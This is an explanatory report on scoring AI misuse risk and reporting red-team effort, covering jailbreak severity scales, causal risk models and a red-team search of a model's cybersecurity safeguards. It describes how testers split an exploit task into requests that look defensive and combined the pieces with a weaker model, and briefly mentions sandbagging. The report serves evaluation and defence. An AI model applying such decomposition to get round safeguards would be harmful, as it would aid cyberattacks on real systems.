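A violation usually matters more in a more capable model, but that alone doesn't rule out an additive score. Suppose expected harm is the violation rate multiplied by the average damage per violation. Model E has a violation rate of 1% and average damage of 100 units, and model F has a rate of 10% and average damage of 20 units. The expected harm per request is 1 unit for E and 2 for F, so E is safer. Adding the raw numbers gives 101 for E and 30 for F, which is the wrong way round. But a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The base-10 logarithms add up to 2 for E and about 2.3 for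 F, which is the right order. (The figures are invented.)

This works only if the company can measure damage in real units, because a capability level has no meaningful logarithm. It is also easy to assign the wrong points. In an example from Smith and Dyer, a person's true preferences are represented by quality of life, on a scale from 0.2 to 1, multiplied by factors for years lived and money spent. Asked for the halfway point in quality, the person would naturally say 0.6. The right answer for an additive score is about 0.45, because each equal step in the score has to multiply quality by the same factor. Similarly, an expert might put the halfway point between violation rates of 0.1% and 10% at about 5%, but if harm is proportional to the violation rate, the halfway point for an additive score is 1%.

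The condition fails when a model's capability changes the trade-off between two other measures. For example, a company might have to choose between two sets of safeguards. Set X gives a violation rate of 1% and a jailbreak success rate of 40%, while set Y gives 3% and 10%. For a model with little dangerous ability, the company might well choose X, since a jailbreak would give attackers little they couldn't find elsewhere. For a model at the Critical level, it might choose Y and accept a higher rate of ordinary violations.

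No additive score can represent both choices. The points for capability are the same whether the company uses X or Y, so they can't affect which gets the better total. If X scores better for the weak model, it must also score better for the Critical one. Changing the weights or using logarithms doesn't help. The company's preferences seem sensible, so the problem is the additive formula.

The company can make a single release decision without a single score. It could set a separate limit for each result, such as a capability level of 3 or lower and a violation rate below 1%, and release the model only if it meets them all. Recoding the levels as 1, 2, 4 and 8 wouldn't change which models pass. Setting the limits still involves judgement, but the limits are explicit.

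### Lord's football numbers

Researchers routinely average ordinal scores, often without problems. The best-known defence of the practice is a short story by Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In it, a retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The first-year students complain that their numbers are too low and that the second-years are laughing at them. A statistician calculates that the machine's original numbers had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 the first-years bought had a mean of 50.3. He concludes that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

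The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, so nobody can add them. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way regardless. To check, the professor draws more than a billion samples of 1,600 numbers. Only two have a mean as far from 54.3 as the first-years' mean was.

The statistician's conclusion is clearly sound, and many critics of Stevens took the story as proof that the type of scale doesn't matter. In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) argue that it does not prove this, because the conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers only label the players, but they also show how far someone has biased the machine towards low numbers. Differences in bias are meaningful. If one draws alternately from two machines, the mean of the combined output is halfway between theirs. The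 mean is therefore a proper measure of bias, and the statistician did nothing that Stevens would forbid. He would have broken Stevens's rule if he had concluded that the first-years were worse at football.

By the same reasoning, an average of capability codes could help detect whether a colleague had altered a spreadsheet, but it wouldn't show which model is more dangerous. Lord mostly agreed. A year after the story, he wrote that reaching an unambiguous conclusion about a property that is only ordinal requires methods that use only the order.

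Averaging ordinal scores also has a practical defence, which Stevens partly accepted. He thought such averaging was strictly improper but often gave useful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. This defence is fair for a 0-to-4 rubric averaged over many experts, where the steps are probably not wildly unequal. It is much weaker for capability levels, because a company may have only two or three, each defined by a different ability, and nobody knows how the steps compare. In the example of models A and B, the whole result depended on the size of one step.

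### Comparisons that remain sound

Testers can still compare two models on the same measure. If they give both models the same cases and attempt limit, have the responses judged equally accurately, and test the version of each system they want to know about, the model with the lower rate did better on that test. The test also has to measure something worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", a definition testers could apply with perfect consistency and still learn nothing about safety.

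Several measures can also support an overall verdict without weights. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that it is then right to prefer the dominant model, provided that preferences are consistent and a better result on one measure is an improvement whatever the other results are. The measures compared this way should all be outcomes. A higher number of red-team hours is neither a good nor a bad result for a model, although it does affect how much to trust the outcomes.

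Dominance is also the most that the analyst's total of level and violation rate can establish. Suppose one model has a lower total than another under every coding that keeps the levels in order. Its level can't be higher, because some coding would make the gap between the levels large enough to reverse the result. If its level is lower, its violation rate can't be higher, because some coding would make the gap too small to compensate. If the levels are the same, its violation rate must be lower. In each case it dominates the other model, so a reader could reach any ranking that holds under every coding by comparing the levels and violation rates separately.

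However, dominance often leaves models unranked. On Anthropic's harmful prompts, Claude Fable 5 had a lower violation rate than Claude Opus 5 both on the API and with the claude.ai system prompt, so it dominates on those two measures. But on Gray Swan's benchmark of hidden instructions, single attacks succeeded slightly more often on Fable 5 than on Opus 5, so neither model dominates when that measure is included.

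Such ties become more common as the number of measures grows. If two models were equally likely to score better on each measure, independently and with no draws, one would dominate in half of cases with two measures but in only about 6% with five. Real measures tend to be related, so dominance is more common than that. But leaving out an important measure can make dominance too easy. Without a measure of wrongly refused requests, a model that refuses everything would dominate almost any other on violations and jailbreaks.

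When neither model dominates, a decision-maker can work through the trade-offs one at a time. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a consultant choosing among five offices. He first drops one office that another dominates and one that is nearly dominated. He then decides that he would accept a commute five minutes longer if 8% more of his clients were nearby. This lets him adjust one office so that all the remaining ones have the same commute, and he can then ignore commuting. He deals with services and size in the same way, using the monthly rent, until one office dominates its last remaining rival. A safety team could similarly ask how many more harmless requests it would let the classifiers block to cut the jailbreak success rate from 10% to 5%. The answer would apply to one model and one decision, and colleagues who disagreed would know which trade-off to dispute.

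## Severity scores and risk models that combine them

When a developer learns of a new jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to respond, based on how dangerous the unlocked help is, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, and how easily other people could find and use it. A severity scale gives points for each of these properties and adds them up. A causal risk model breaks the path from would-be attacker to successful attack into steps and multiplies the numbers for each step.

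### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. The scale rates a single jailbreak, not a whole model, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Assessors score the jailbreak on four axes, add the scores and convert the total into a level.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
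|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is at expert level, or speeds experts up significantly, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
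| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases through a website, gets CJS-0 because tutorials already teach it.

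The axes use some of the same evidence that a system card reports. Capability gain depends partly on what the model can do, ease of weaponization on how often attempts succeed, and discoverability on how hard the technique is to find. But capability gain is different from a capability level. A jailbreak of a model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity could provide no capability gain if it only unlocked a scan that free software can already do.

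### When adding the points is sound

Adding a capability level to a violation rate is a mistake because they have no common unit. Capability gain and discoverability have no common unit either, but adding their scores may be justified if the points on each axis are logarithms, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind, since it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

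The sum is then valid only if one point represents about the same multiple on every axis. The following example uses invented scores and a simplified version of the scale, in which every axis runs from 0 to 4. Jailbreak X helps experts work much faster on a few kinds of attack, but it takes skilled prompting and is hard to find. Jailbreak Y is a widely shared prompt that nearly always works but offers little that public tools don't.

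| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The next table shows how severe each jailbreak would be under three assumptions about what a point is worth.

| What one point multiplies severity by | X | Y | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on every axis | 6,561 | 6,561 | Neither |
| 10 for capability gain, 2 for the others | 160,000 | 1,280 | X, by a factor of 125 |
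| 2 for capability gain, 5 for the others | 10,000 | 156,250 | Y, by a factor of about 16 |

The two jailbreaks are equally severe only under the first assumption. "Logarithmic in spirit" is a looser claim than that assumption, so equal totals are weak evidence of equal severity.

Even if X and Y were equally severe, they would call for different responses. The model's developer might have weeks to repair X quietly, while attackers could already be using Y. Publishing the four scores next to the level would preserve this information. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws, already does this with a short code that lists the ratings behind each score.

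Overlap between the axes can also distort the sum. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. A technique that needs many retries also scores low on ease of weaponization. To separate the two axes, Anthropic counts cybersecurity expertise towards capability gain and skill with language models towards ease. But an unreliable technique could easily lose points on both axes for the same fault, which would apply the same reduction twice in the underlying product.

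### Why zero capability gain ends the scoring

If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, the scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, however well known or easy to use it is. A logarithmic scale needs a rule like this because zero has no logarithm. Zero capability gain should make the whole product zero, and no number of points can express that. The breadth axis doesn't need such a rule, because a score of 0 there means that the technique works on one vulnerability, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

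0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, has a severity score without such a rule. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of AI companies whose models are vulnerable, BM is the share of models that are vulnerable, RT is the share of subjects on which the technique works, and FD measures how dangerous the output is. The formula is simple and open, as 0DIN intends, but it can rank a harmless technique above a dangerous one. A technique that works on every model and subject but produces worthless output scores 7.0. A technique that works on only one of 45 models from five companies, but gives the most dangerous output possible on every subject, scores about 6.5.

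Anthropic's rule avoids that mistake, but it makes severity jump sharply when the capability gain score goes from 0 to 1. In the simplified scale, suppose a jailbreak scores 1 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability. It gets CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but a gain of 1 brings its total to 10, higher than X or Y. A tiny gain should mean a tiny severity, so the scale can overrate popular jailbreaks that help attackers only slightly.

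The drop matters for borderline cases such as the "fix this code" technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5. Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could produce the same results supports a capability gain of 0. An assessor who thought Fable 5 saved attackers even a little time could score the gain as 1 and reach a much higher level.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The gain would have been large in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model gets CJS-0. A CJS level therefore needs a date. Discoverability, by contrast, can increase over time, since a secret technique may become public the next day.

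### Judgement can only raise the level

Assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if a jailbreak reveals an especially dangerous flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other open problems. This option partly corrects a weakness of sums, in which low scores on some axes can offset a very high score on another. For example, a narrow, unreliable jailbreak could have a modest total even if it exposed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

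The rule also makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result, but the company can still influence the level through the four scores, especially the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 newsletter article, warns that a framework run by the companies whose models it covers will have a credibility problem. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

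Letting assessors raise scores but not lower them biases the results upwards. Suppose 100 jailbreaks all deserve CJS-2, but the calculation puts 20 of them at CJS-1, 60 at CJS-2 and 20 at CJS-3. Assessors who spot every mistake can correct the first 20 but not the last 20, so the average ends up at 2.2 instead of 2, assuming equal steps between levels. This bias is reasonable in an emergency, when missing a serious jailbreak is usually worse than overreacting to a minor one. But a later count of the CJS-3 jailbreaks in each company's models would include some that should have been rated lower.

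### What happened with CVSS

The closest precedent for the scale is CVSS, which gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10. In version 3, an analyst picks a category for each property of a flaw, and a formula replaces each category with a number. For example, a flaw that attackers can exploit over a network gets 0.85 for that property, and one that requires physical contact with the machine gets 0.2.

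In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued that the CVSS formula does arithmetic on categories that only have an order, and that its designers hadn't justified the numbers or the way the formula combines them. They also objected that organisations use the score as a measure of risk, although CVSS describes only the technical severity of a flaw.

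The first criticism applies directly to CJS, whose points also start as ordered descriptions. The second criticism applies less strongly, because capability gain and discoverability reflect something about real attackers. But the axes leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a customer service chatbot and a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. The same jailbreak would be far more dangerous on the second model.

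CVSS has done badly as a guide to which flaws to fix first. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research which found that relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. A rival system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to the newsletter, EPSS can help organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. People can also check EPSS forecasts against what happens, which they cannot do with a CVSS severity of 7.5.

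The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method called SSVC, which Spring and colleagues helped create. SSVC uses a decision tree. An analyst answers questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and the answers lead to an action. SSVC never adds the answers together, so any numbers assigned to them would not affect the result.

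A rough shared scale is still useful. Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, but points out that developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to step in. Resilient Cyber criticizes CVSS, but thinks the worst outcome would be for every company and regulator to use its own incompatible scale. Other developers may also be moving toward a shared scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style scale that also accounts for scope and ease of deployment.

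This defence is strongest at the ends of the scale. A jailbreak that scores higher than another on all four axes ranks as more severe, whatever a point on each axis is worth. So the scale can safely put a public prompt that unlocks many serious attacks above a minor, obscure trick. In the middle, where X and Y have the same total for opposite reasons, the scale gives much less guidance. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and the scale is probably good enough for that.

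### A model in which the units cancel

A causal risk model avoids points altogether. It starts with the people who might misuse a model and estimates what happens to them at each step:

extra successes per year = would-be misusers per year × share who get past the safeguards × rise in each one's chance of success

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a certain kind of attack, but only 5% are willing to make the considerable effort needed to get past its safeguards. The model's help raises the chance of success for each of those 50 people by 10 percentage points, say from 2% to 12%. The result is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 extra successful attacks a year.

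The units are consistent because people per year times successes per person gives successes per year. Multiplying by the average damage per success would give damage per year, for example in dollars. This calculation doesn't require deciding how many points of capability are worth one point of jailbreak success.

If the model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the rise in their chance of success is zero and so is the product, even if the jailbreak success rate is 100%. The risk model therefore gives the same result as Anthropic's zero rule, but without a special rule or a steep drop. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would lead to 0.05 extra successes a year, or about one every 20 years.

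Each kind of result in a system card informs a different part of this calculation. Capability affects how much the model raises the chance of success, but a classification such as CB-1 or "High" doesn't give the size of that increase. Measuring it would take something like a trial comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. Jailbreak results help estimate the share of people who get past the safeguards.

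The violation rate affects the same share, because some people will get help just by asking. If v is the chance that a plain request works and w is the share willing to spend the effort on a bypass, then:

share who get past the safeguards = v + (1 − v) × w

With v at 2% and w at 5%, the share is 6.9%, and the 1,000 misusers have about 6.9 extra successes a year. The formula assumes that one answer gives an attacker all the help they need, that everyone who makes the effort gets past the safeguards, and that people who get help by asking are no more or less determined than the rest. It can combine a violation rate with jailbreak findings because both now describe the same people attempting the same thing. Anthropic's general figure of 5.33% can't be used for v, because the developer needs the rate for this kind of attack on the version of the system that the attackers use.

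### Where red-team effort fits

The product does not include red-team hours. If someone replaced the 5% with 40 hours of red teaming, the result would be 1,000 × 40 × 0.10 = 4,000 successes times hours per year, which is not a measure of harm.

The hours help the developer estimate the 5%, but the developer also needs to know how much effort misusers are prepared to spend. The table gives an invented example for the same 1,000 people.

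| Effort a bypass takes | Share willing to spend that much | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 20% | 20 |
| 40 hours | 5% | 5 |
| 200 hours | 1% | 1 |

Suppose misusers would need at least as long as the red team to find a bypass. If the team searches for 10 hours and finds nothing, misusers would need more than 10 hours, so there could be up to 20 extra successes a year. After 40 hours without a bypass, the upper limit falls to 5, and after 200 hours it falls to 1. More searching only narrows the range in which the true number could lie.

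These limits are too optimistic, because a search can fail through bad luck. By the rule of three, a 40-hour search that finds no bypass shows with 95% confidence only that the average time to a bypass is more than about 13 hours. Misusers may also be better than the red team at finding bypasses. A developer should therefore use a range for the share, and widen it if the search was short or the team inexperienced.

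### From red-team findings to a safety case

Clymer and colleagues (2025) work through this approach in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their example, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards and uses the results to estimate how much effort a misuser would need to evade them. The developer then puts this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the extra effort would discourage or delay misuse, and so how much risk remains.

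The developer keeps updating the estimate after release because one public jailbreak can change the required effort overnight. In the invented case above, suppose the would-be misusers are spread evenly over the year and someone posts a working jailbreak that raises the share who get through from 5% to 100%. If the developer blocks it after a week, the total for the year rises from 5 extra successes to about 6.8. If blocking it takes three months, the total is about 29. A risk model can include both how hard a jailbreak is to find and how quickly the developer blocks it, and the second can matter more.

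Anthropic used a similar order in an earlier report on its safeguards. It started with a threat model, then covered red-team results and rapid response, and finally argued that the safeguards were sufficient overall. It also acknowledged that their effectiveness might change and promised to keep monitoring it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, applies causal modelling to cyberattacks in more detail. For each attack scenario, the researchers estimate the risk without AI, then how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The estimates of AI's effect depend on the model's scores on capability tests, so the risk can be recalculated when a new model scores higher.

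Most of the numbers come from a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. The researchers also had language models play the experts, and compared the results. They put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a probability attached to each link. A computer then draws a possible value for every factor, calculates the risk and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible risks, some more likely than others.

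Some inputs can come from measurements instead of expert opinion. The jailbreak costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* could help estimate the share of would-be criminals who get past the safeguards. Many of them could afford the few hundred dollars it costs to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the researchers would still have to find out how many would spend it.

How much a model raises an attacker's chance of success also depends on how hard its rivals are to jailbreak. If an attacker can get equally good help from a rival that is easy to jailbreak, access to a better-protected model adds nothing to what the attacker could already do. Stronger safeguards on one model reduce the total number of successful attacks only if attackers can't simply switch to another.

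### Guesses, dependence and false precision

The most obvious objection to causal models is that many of the inputs are guesses. No one has counted the would-be misusers of a model or observed how much effort they would spend. Suppose we are 90% confident that each of the three numbers in the invented case is within a factor of five of its true value. The estimate would then range from 0.04 extra successes a year, with all three at their lowest, to 625, with all three at their highest.

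The three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent, and each number is as likely to be five times too low as five times too high, the 90% range for the result is about 0.3 to 80. The average over all the possibilities is about 20, although multiplying the three best guesses gives only 5, because large underestimates raise the average by more than equally large overestimates lower it. A developer that multiplies its best guesses and publishes the answer will therefore tend to understate the expected risk and hide how uncertain it is.

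A Delphi process helps show how far experts disagree, but it can't supply missing facts. Ten experts who have read the same few reports on cybercrime may agree closely and still be wrong, and so may language models that learned from those reports.

The inputs may also depend on one another. The calculation above multiplied the 5% of 1,000 people willing to spend the effort by an average rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of success. But the most determined misusers may be skilled people who need little help. If those 50 people gain only 2 points each, there is one extra success a year. If they are mostly beginners who gain 30 points, there are 15. The average rise across all 1,000 people could be 10 points in both cases, so the developer has to estimate the rise for those who would get through.

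A more capable model may attract more misusers. If it doubles both their number and the help each one gets, the risk is four times as high. A Bayesian network can represent such links, but only if researchers think of them and can estimate their strength.

Readers may also mistake "five extra attacks a year" for a measurement and forget that it came from three guesses. The figure covers only the route described in the risk model. It leaves out attacks by anyone who stole the AI model's weights, because they wouldn't have to get past the external safeguards.

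Despite these problems, a causal model can be quite reliable for comparing two options, because the unknown inputs often cancel. If a new classifier cuts the share of would-be misusers who get through from 5% to 1%, the risk from this route falls to a fifth, whether there are 200 of them or 5,000. For this comparison, the developer needs good evidence about the share and a reason to think that the other inputs stay the same.

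A severity scale is still more practical when a team has to respond to a report within hours. But developers could use risk models to improve the scale beforehand. They could estimate how many extra successes each of a set of past jailbreaks would cause, then check how that number changes with one more point on each axis. If a point of capability gain multiplied the number by ten and a point on any other axis doubled it, capability gain should count for about 3.3 times as much as each of the others.

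## How to report red-team effort

People building a risk model can use a red team's hours only if they know what the team was looking for, which system it attacked and how the search ended. The sentence "the model survived 74 hours of red teaming" omits all three.

### What to state, and why

A red-team report should begin with the failure the testers were looking for and the criterion for success. Testers paid to find universal jailbreaks may ignore dozens of narrow ones. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. They also score the user's request separately from the model's response. A single score could hide the difference between a malicious request that got a useless answer and an innocent one that got a dangerous answer.

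The report should name the version of the system and the safeguards that were running. The UK AI Security Institute points out that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so testers sometimes attack one layer at a time. Getting past only the model's refusals is a smaller achievement than getting past the classifiers as well.

Access and feedback affect how quickly a team learns. A tester who sees each classifier's verdict can work out within minutes which phrase caused a block, while one who sees only a refusal has to guess. Readers also need to know how many people searched, their skills, and whether they had attacked the same company's safeguards before.

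A report should give separate figures for hours, queries and compute, because they can't be converted into one another. It should also label the hours as working time or clock time, and as measured or estimated. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the hours that participants spent in a bug bounty programme. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which participants were active and multiplied the count by a block length, choosing the length that best matched the hours participants had reported in a survey. They also calculated the uncertainty of the total and warned that people may overstate their own hours. The paper's subtitle mentions "Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming" without indicating that the hours were estimated.

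The methods a team didn't try matter as much as the ones it did, because a search provides almost no evidence about attacks it couldn't have found. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good model. Timm and colleagues report random and expert-chosen combinations of techniques separately, and they name examples of the adaptive attacks they left out. They tested 1,500 combinations, out of what they estimate to be more than 100 million.

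The stopping rule shows whether the length of the search was fixed in advance. Suppose a team finds a new jailbreak every 20 hours on average, at a constant rate, and the developer extends the search until 40 hours pass without one. The search will last about 128 hours on average. The developer could then truthfully report that the last 40 hours of testing found no new jailbreaks, even though the system would be as easy to break as it was at the start.

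If the developer fixes the system during red-teaming, the team's work before and after the fix counts as separate searches of different systems. For example, if a team works for 60 hours and the developer changes the classifier after 50, the team has spent only 10 hours on the version that the public will use.

Finally, the report should list every find, with its severity and how much effort the team had spent when they found it. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this for attack strategies tried one after another. It records which strategy first succeeded for each harmful goal, and plots the share of goals reached against the number of strategies tried. The same information is useful for a human search. Suppose a team makes four finds in 74 hours. Finds at hours 3, 5, 8 and 11 would suggest that the team had run out of ideas that work, while finds at hours 20, 41, 58 and 72 would suggest that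 another week would produce more.

### Two searches of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs both attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic. The table compares Anthropic's account of each search with the items above.

| Item | Trajectory Labs | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure sought and success criterion | Given: a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw, or a universal jailbreak | Partly given: output that an attacker could weaponise |
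| System version and safeguards | Model given, version of the classifiers missing | Model given, version of the classifiers missing |
| Access and feedback | Missing | Missing |
| Who searched, and their skill | Firm named, number of people and skill missing | Firm named, number of people and skill missing |
| Hours | About 74 | Missing |
| Queries | Over 6,500 | Over 6,700, with automated and manual prompts counted together |
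| Compute | Missing | Missing |
| Methods tried and not tried | One method described, the rest missing | Missing |
| Stopping rule | Missing | Missing |
| Fixes during the search | Missing | Missing |
| Finds, with severity and effort | 11 candidate breaks described, without a severity level or time for each | No weaponisable output |

Over 6,500 requests in 74 hours is about one every 41 seconds. A person could hardly write and read that many by hand, so programs probably sent many of them, and the team may have tried far fewer separate ideas. The 10a Labs figure of 6,700 prompts is even harder to interpret, because a program sending one a second would finish in under two hours, while people writing them by hand could take weeks. The firm's finding that refusals were "consistently restrictive" isn't a rate.

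Anthropic gives much more information about what Trajectory Labs found. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, Fable 5.1 had found and patched the flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as writing a fix, testing it, or explaining a type of flaw. These requests did not give Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

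Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, weaker model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which involved the Log4Shell flaw, Fable 5.1 wrote some components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

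Anthropic concludes that the testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Both conclusions fit its description of the transcripts. Whether Fable 5.1 helped is less clear. Anthropic expects less capable models would do about as well by themselves, but reports no test of this. Trajectory Labs could check by giving the weaker model the same four tasks, with the same amount of human effort and no material from Fable 5.1. If the weaker model failed, the pieces Fable 5.1 supplied would have made a real difference to the attack, even though each complied with the policy.

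Trajectory Labs' view of the 11 cases is also missing. Its testers reported them as candidate breaks, and they may or may not accept Anthropic's reading.

### Replacing "survived 74 hours"

"Survived" makes the hours sound like a score that the model earned. A better version gives the search and then its result:

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for known flaws out of Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The testers found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got a working exploit by combining its output with a weaker model's.

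This version uses only published facts. With the missing items, it could continue as follows, although every detail here is invented:

> Three malware analysts, all new to these safeguards, searched for exploits. They could see when a classifier blocked a request but not why. They didn't try automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They stopped when their contract ended, and Anthropic changed nothing during the search. They found the four exploits after 19, 33, 52 and 70 hours.

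The second passage would change how a reader interprets the first, because it shows that the team was still getting results near the end and had left out a method that has broken strong safeguards before.

### Planting weaknesses

The more likely a search was to find a jailbreak if one existed, the more finding nothing should lower readers' estimate that one exists. Even a complete description of the search leaves readers to guess this detection probability. Seeding measures it directly. The developer plants known weaknesses in a private copy of the system, such as letting one uncommon language bypass the classifier, and counts how many the testers find without being told what or where they are.

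If the testers find 14 of 20 planted weaknesses, the estimated detection probability is 70%. With only 20 planted weaknesses, this estimate is rough, and its 95% range is about 48% to 85%. If the same team also found seven weaknesses that nobody had planted, the best guess would be that there are ten such weaknesses in all (7 ÷ 0.7), with three still unfound.

The planted weaknesses have to resemble the real ones. A developer's staff may plant the kinds of flaw that its testers already know how to find, and the estimate will then be too high. An outside group could choose the weaknesses instead. Each kind of failure also needs its own estimate. If 18 of the 20 weaknesses allow only narrow jailbreaks and the testers miss both of the universal ones, the overall 70% detection rate does not show how likely they are to find a universal jailbreak.

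The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

### Comparing two teams' finds

Overlap estimates need no planted weaknesses. Two teams search the same system independently and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the failures that exist, its 10 finds are a third of the total:

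estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures out of an estimated 30, so about 12 remain unseen. The joint search therefore had a detection probability of about 60%. These numbers are invented, but ecologists use the same method to count fish.

With so few shared finds, the estimate is imprecise. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions a correction for small counts by the statistician Chapman. The correction adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, giving 13 × 11 ÷ 5 − 1, or about 28. The approximate 95% range runs from 18, the number of failures already found, to about 41. A disagreement over whether two jailbreaks are the same can also change the estimate a lot. With 3 shared finds instead of 4, the simple formula gives 40, and with 5 it gives 24.

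The estimate is too low when some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 55 failures. Five are so obvious that both teams find them, and each team has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the other 50. On average, each team finds 15 failures, and seven of these are found by both teams. The formula estimates a total of 15 × 15 ÷ 7, or about 32 failures. Together the teams have found 23 different failures, so they would think about nine remained, when 32 actually did. The obvious failures increase the overlap, which makes each team seem better at finding failures than it is.

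Overlap estimates also come out too low when teams share methods. Theodoro tested such estimates on the logs of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known. Two of the logs tended to lose records in the same outages. In runs of roughly 330 actions, an estimate based on those two logs was on average 54 actions too low, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro instead compared the logs with a record of the system's final state, which missed actions for different reasons, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the same 277 runs.

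For red teaming, this suggests pairing teams that work differently, such as people writing prompts by hand and a program that adapts its own attacks. Two teams that learned from the same public jailbreaks will find and miss many of the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. Dividing the policy areas between the teams would make the estimate too high, because they would share few finds. Theodoro also found that nothing in the estimates showed when they were wrong, so readers need a description of how the teams differed.

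Seeding is better than measuring overlap when a search finds nothing, as with universal jailbreaks on Fable 5.1, because two empty lists have no overlap. Overlap is more useful when teams find dozens of narrow failures, as long as readers treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

### What official guidance asks for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidelines published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that developers document each red-team exercise. The documentation should cover the risks the exercise addresses, its goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time available to the team. It should also summarise the results, including the team's own view of the outcome.

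Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs search leaves out several of these items, including the team's composition, its access and its own interpretation. The US list omits separate figures for queries and compute, a stopping rule, and the effort spent on each find. It includes "time available", but that is a budget and doesn't show how long the team took to succeed.

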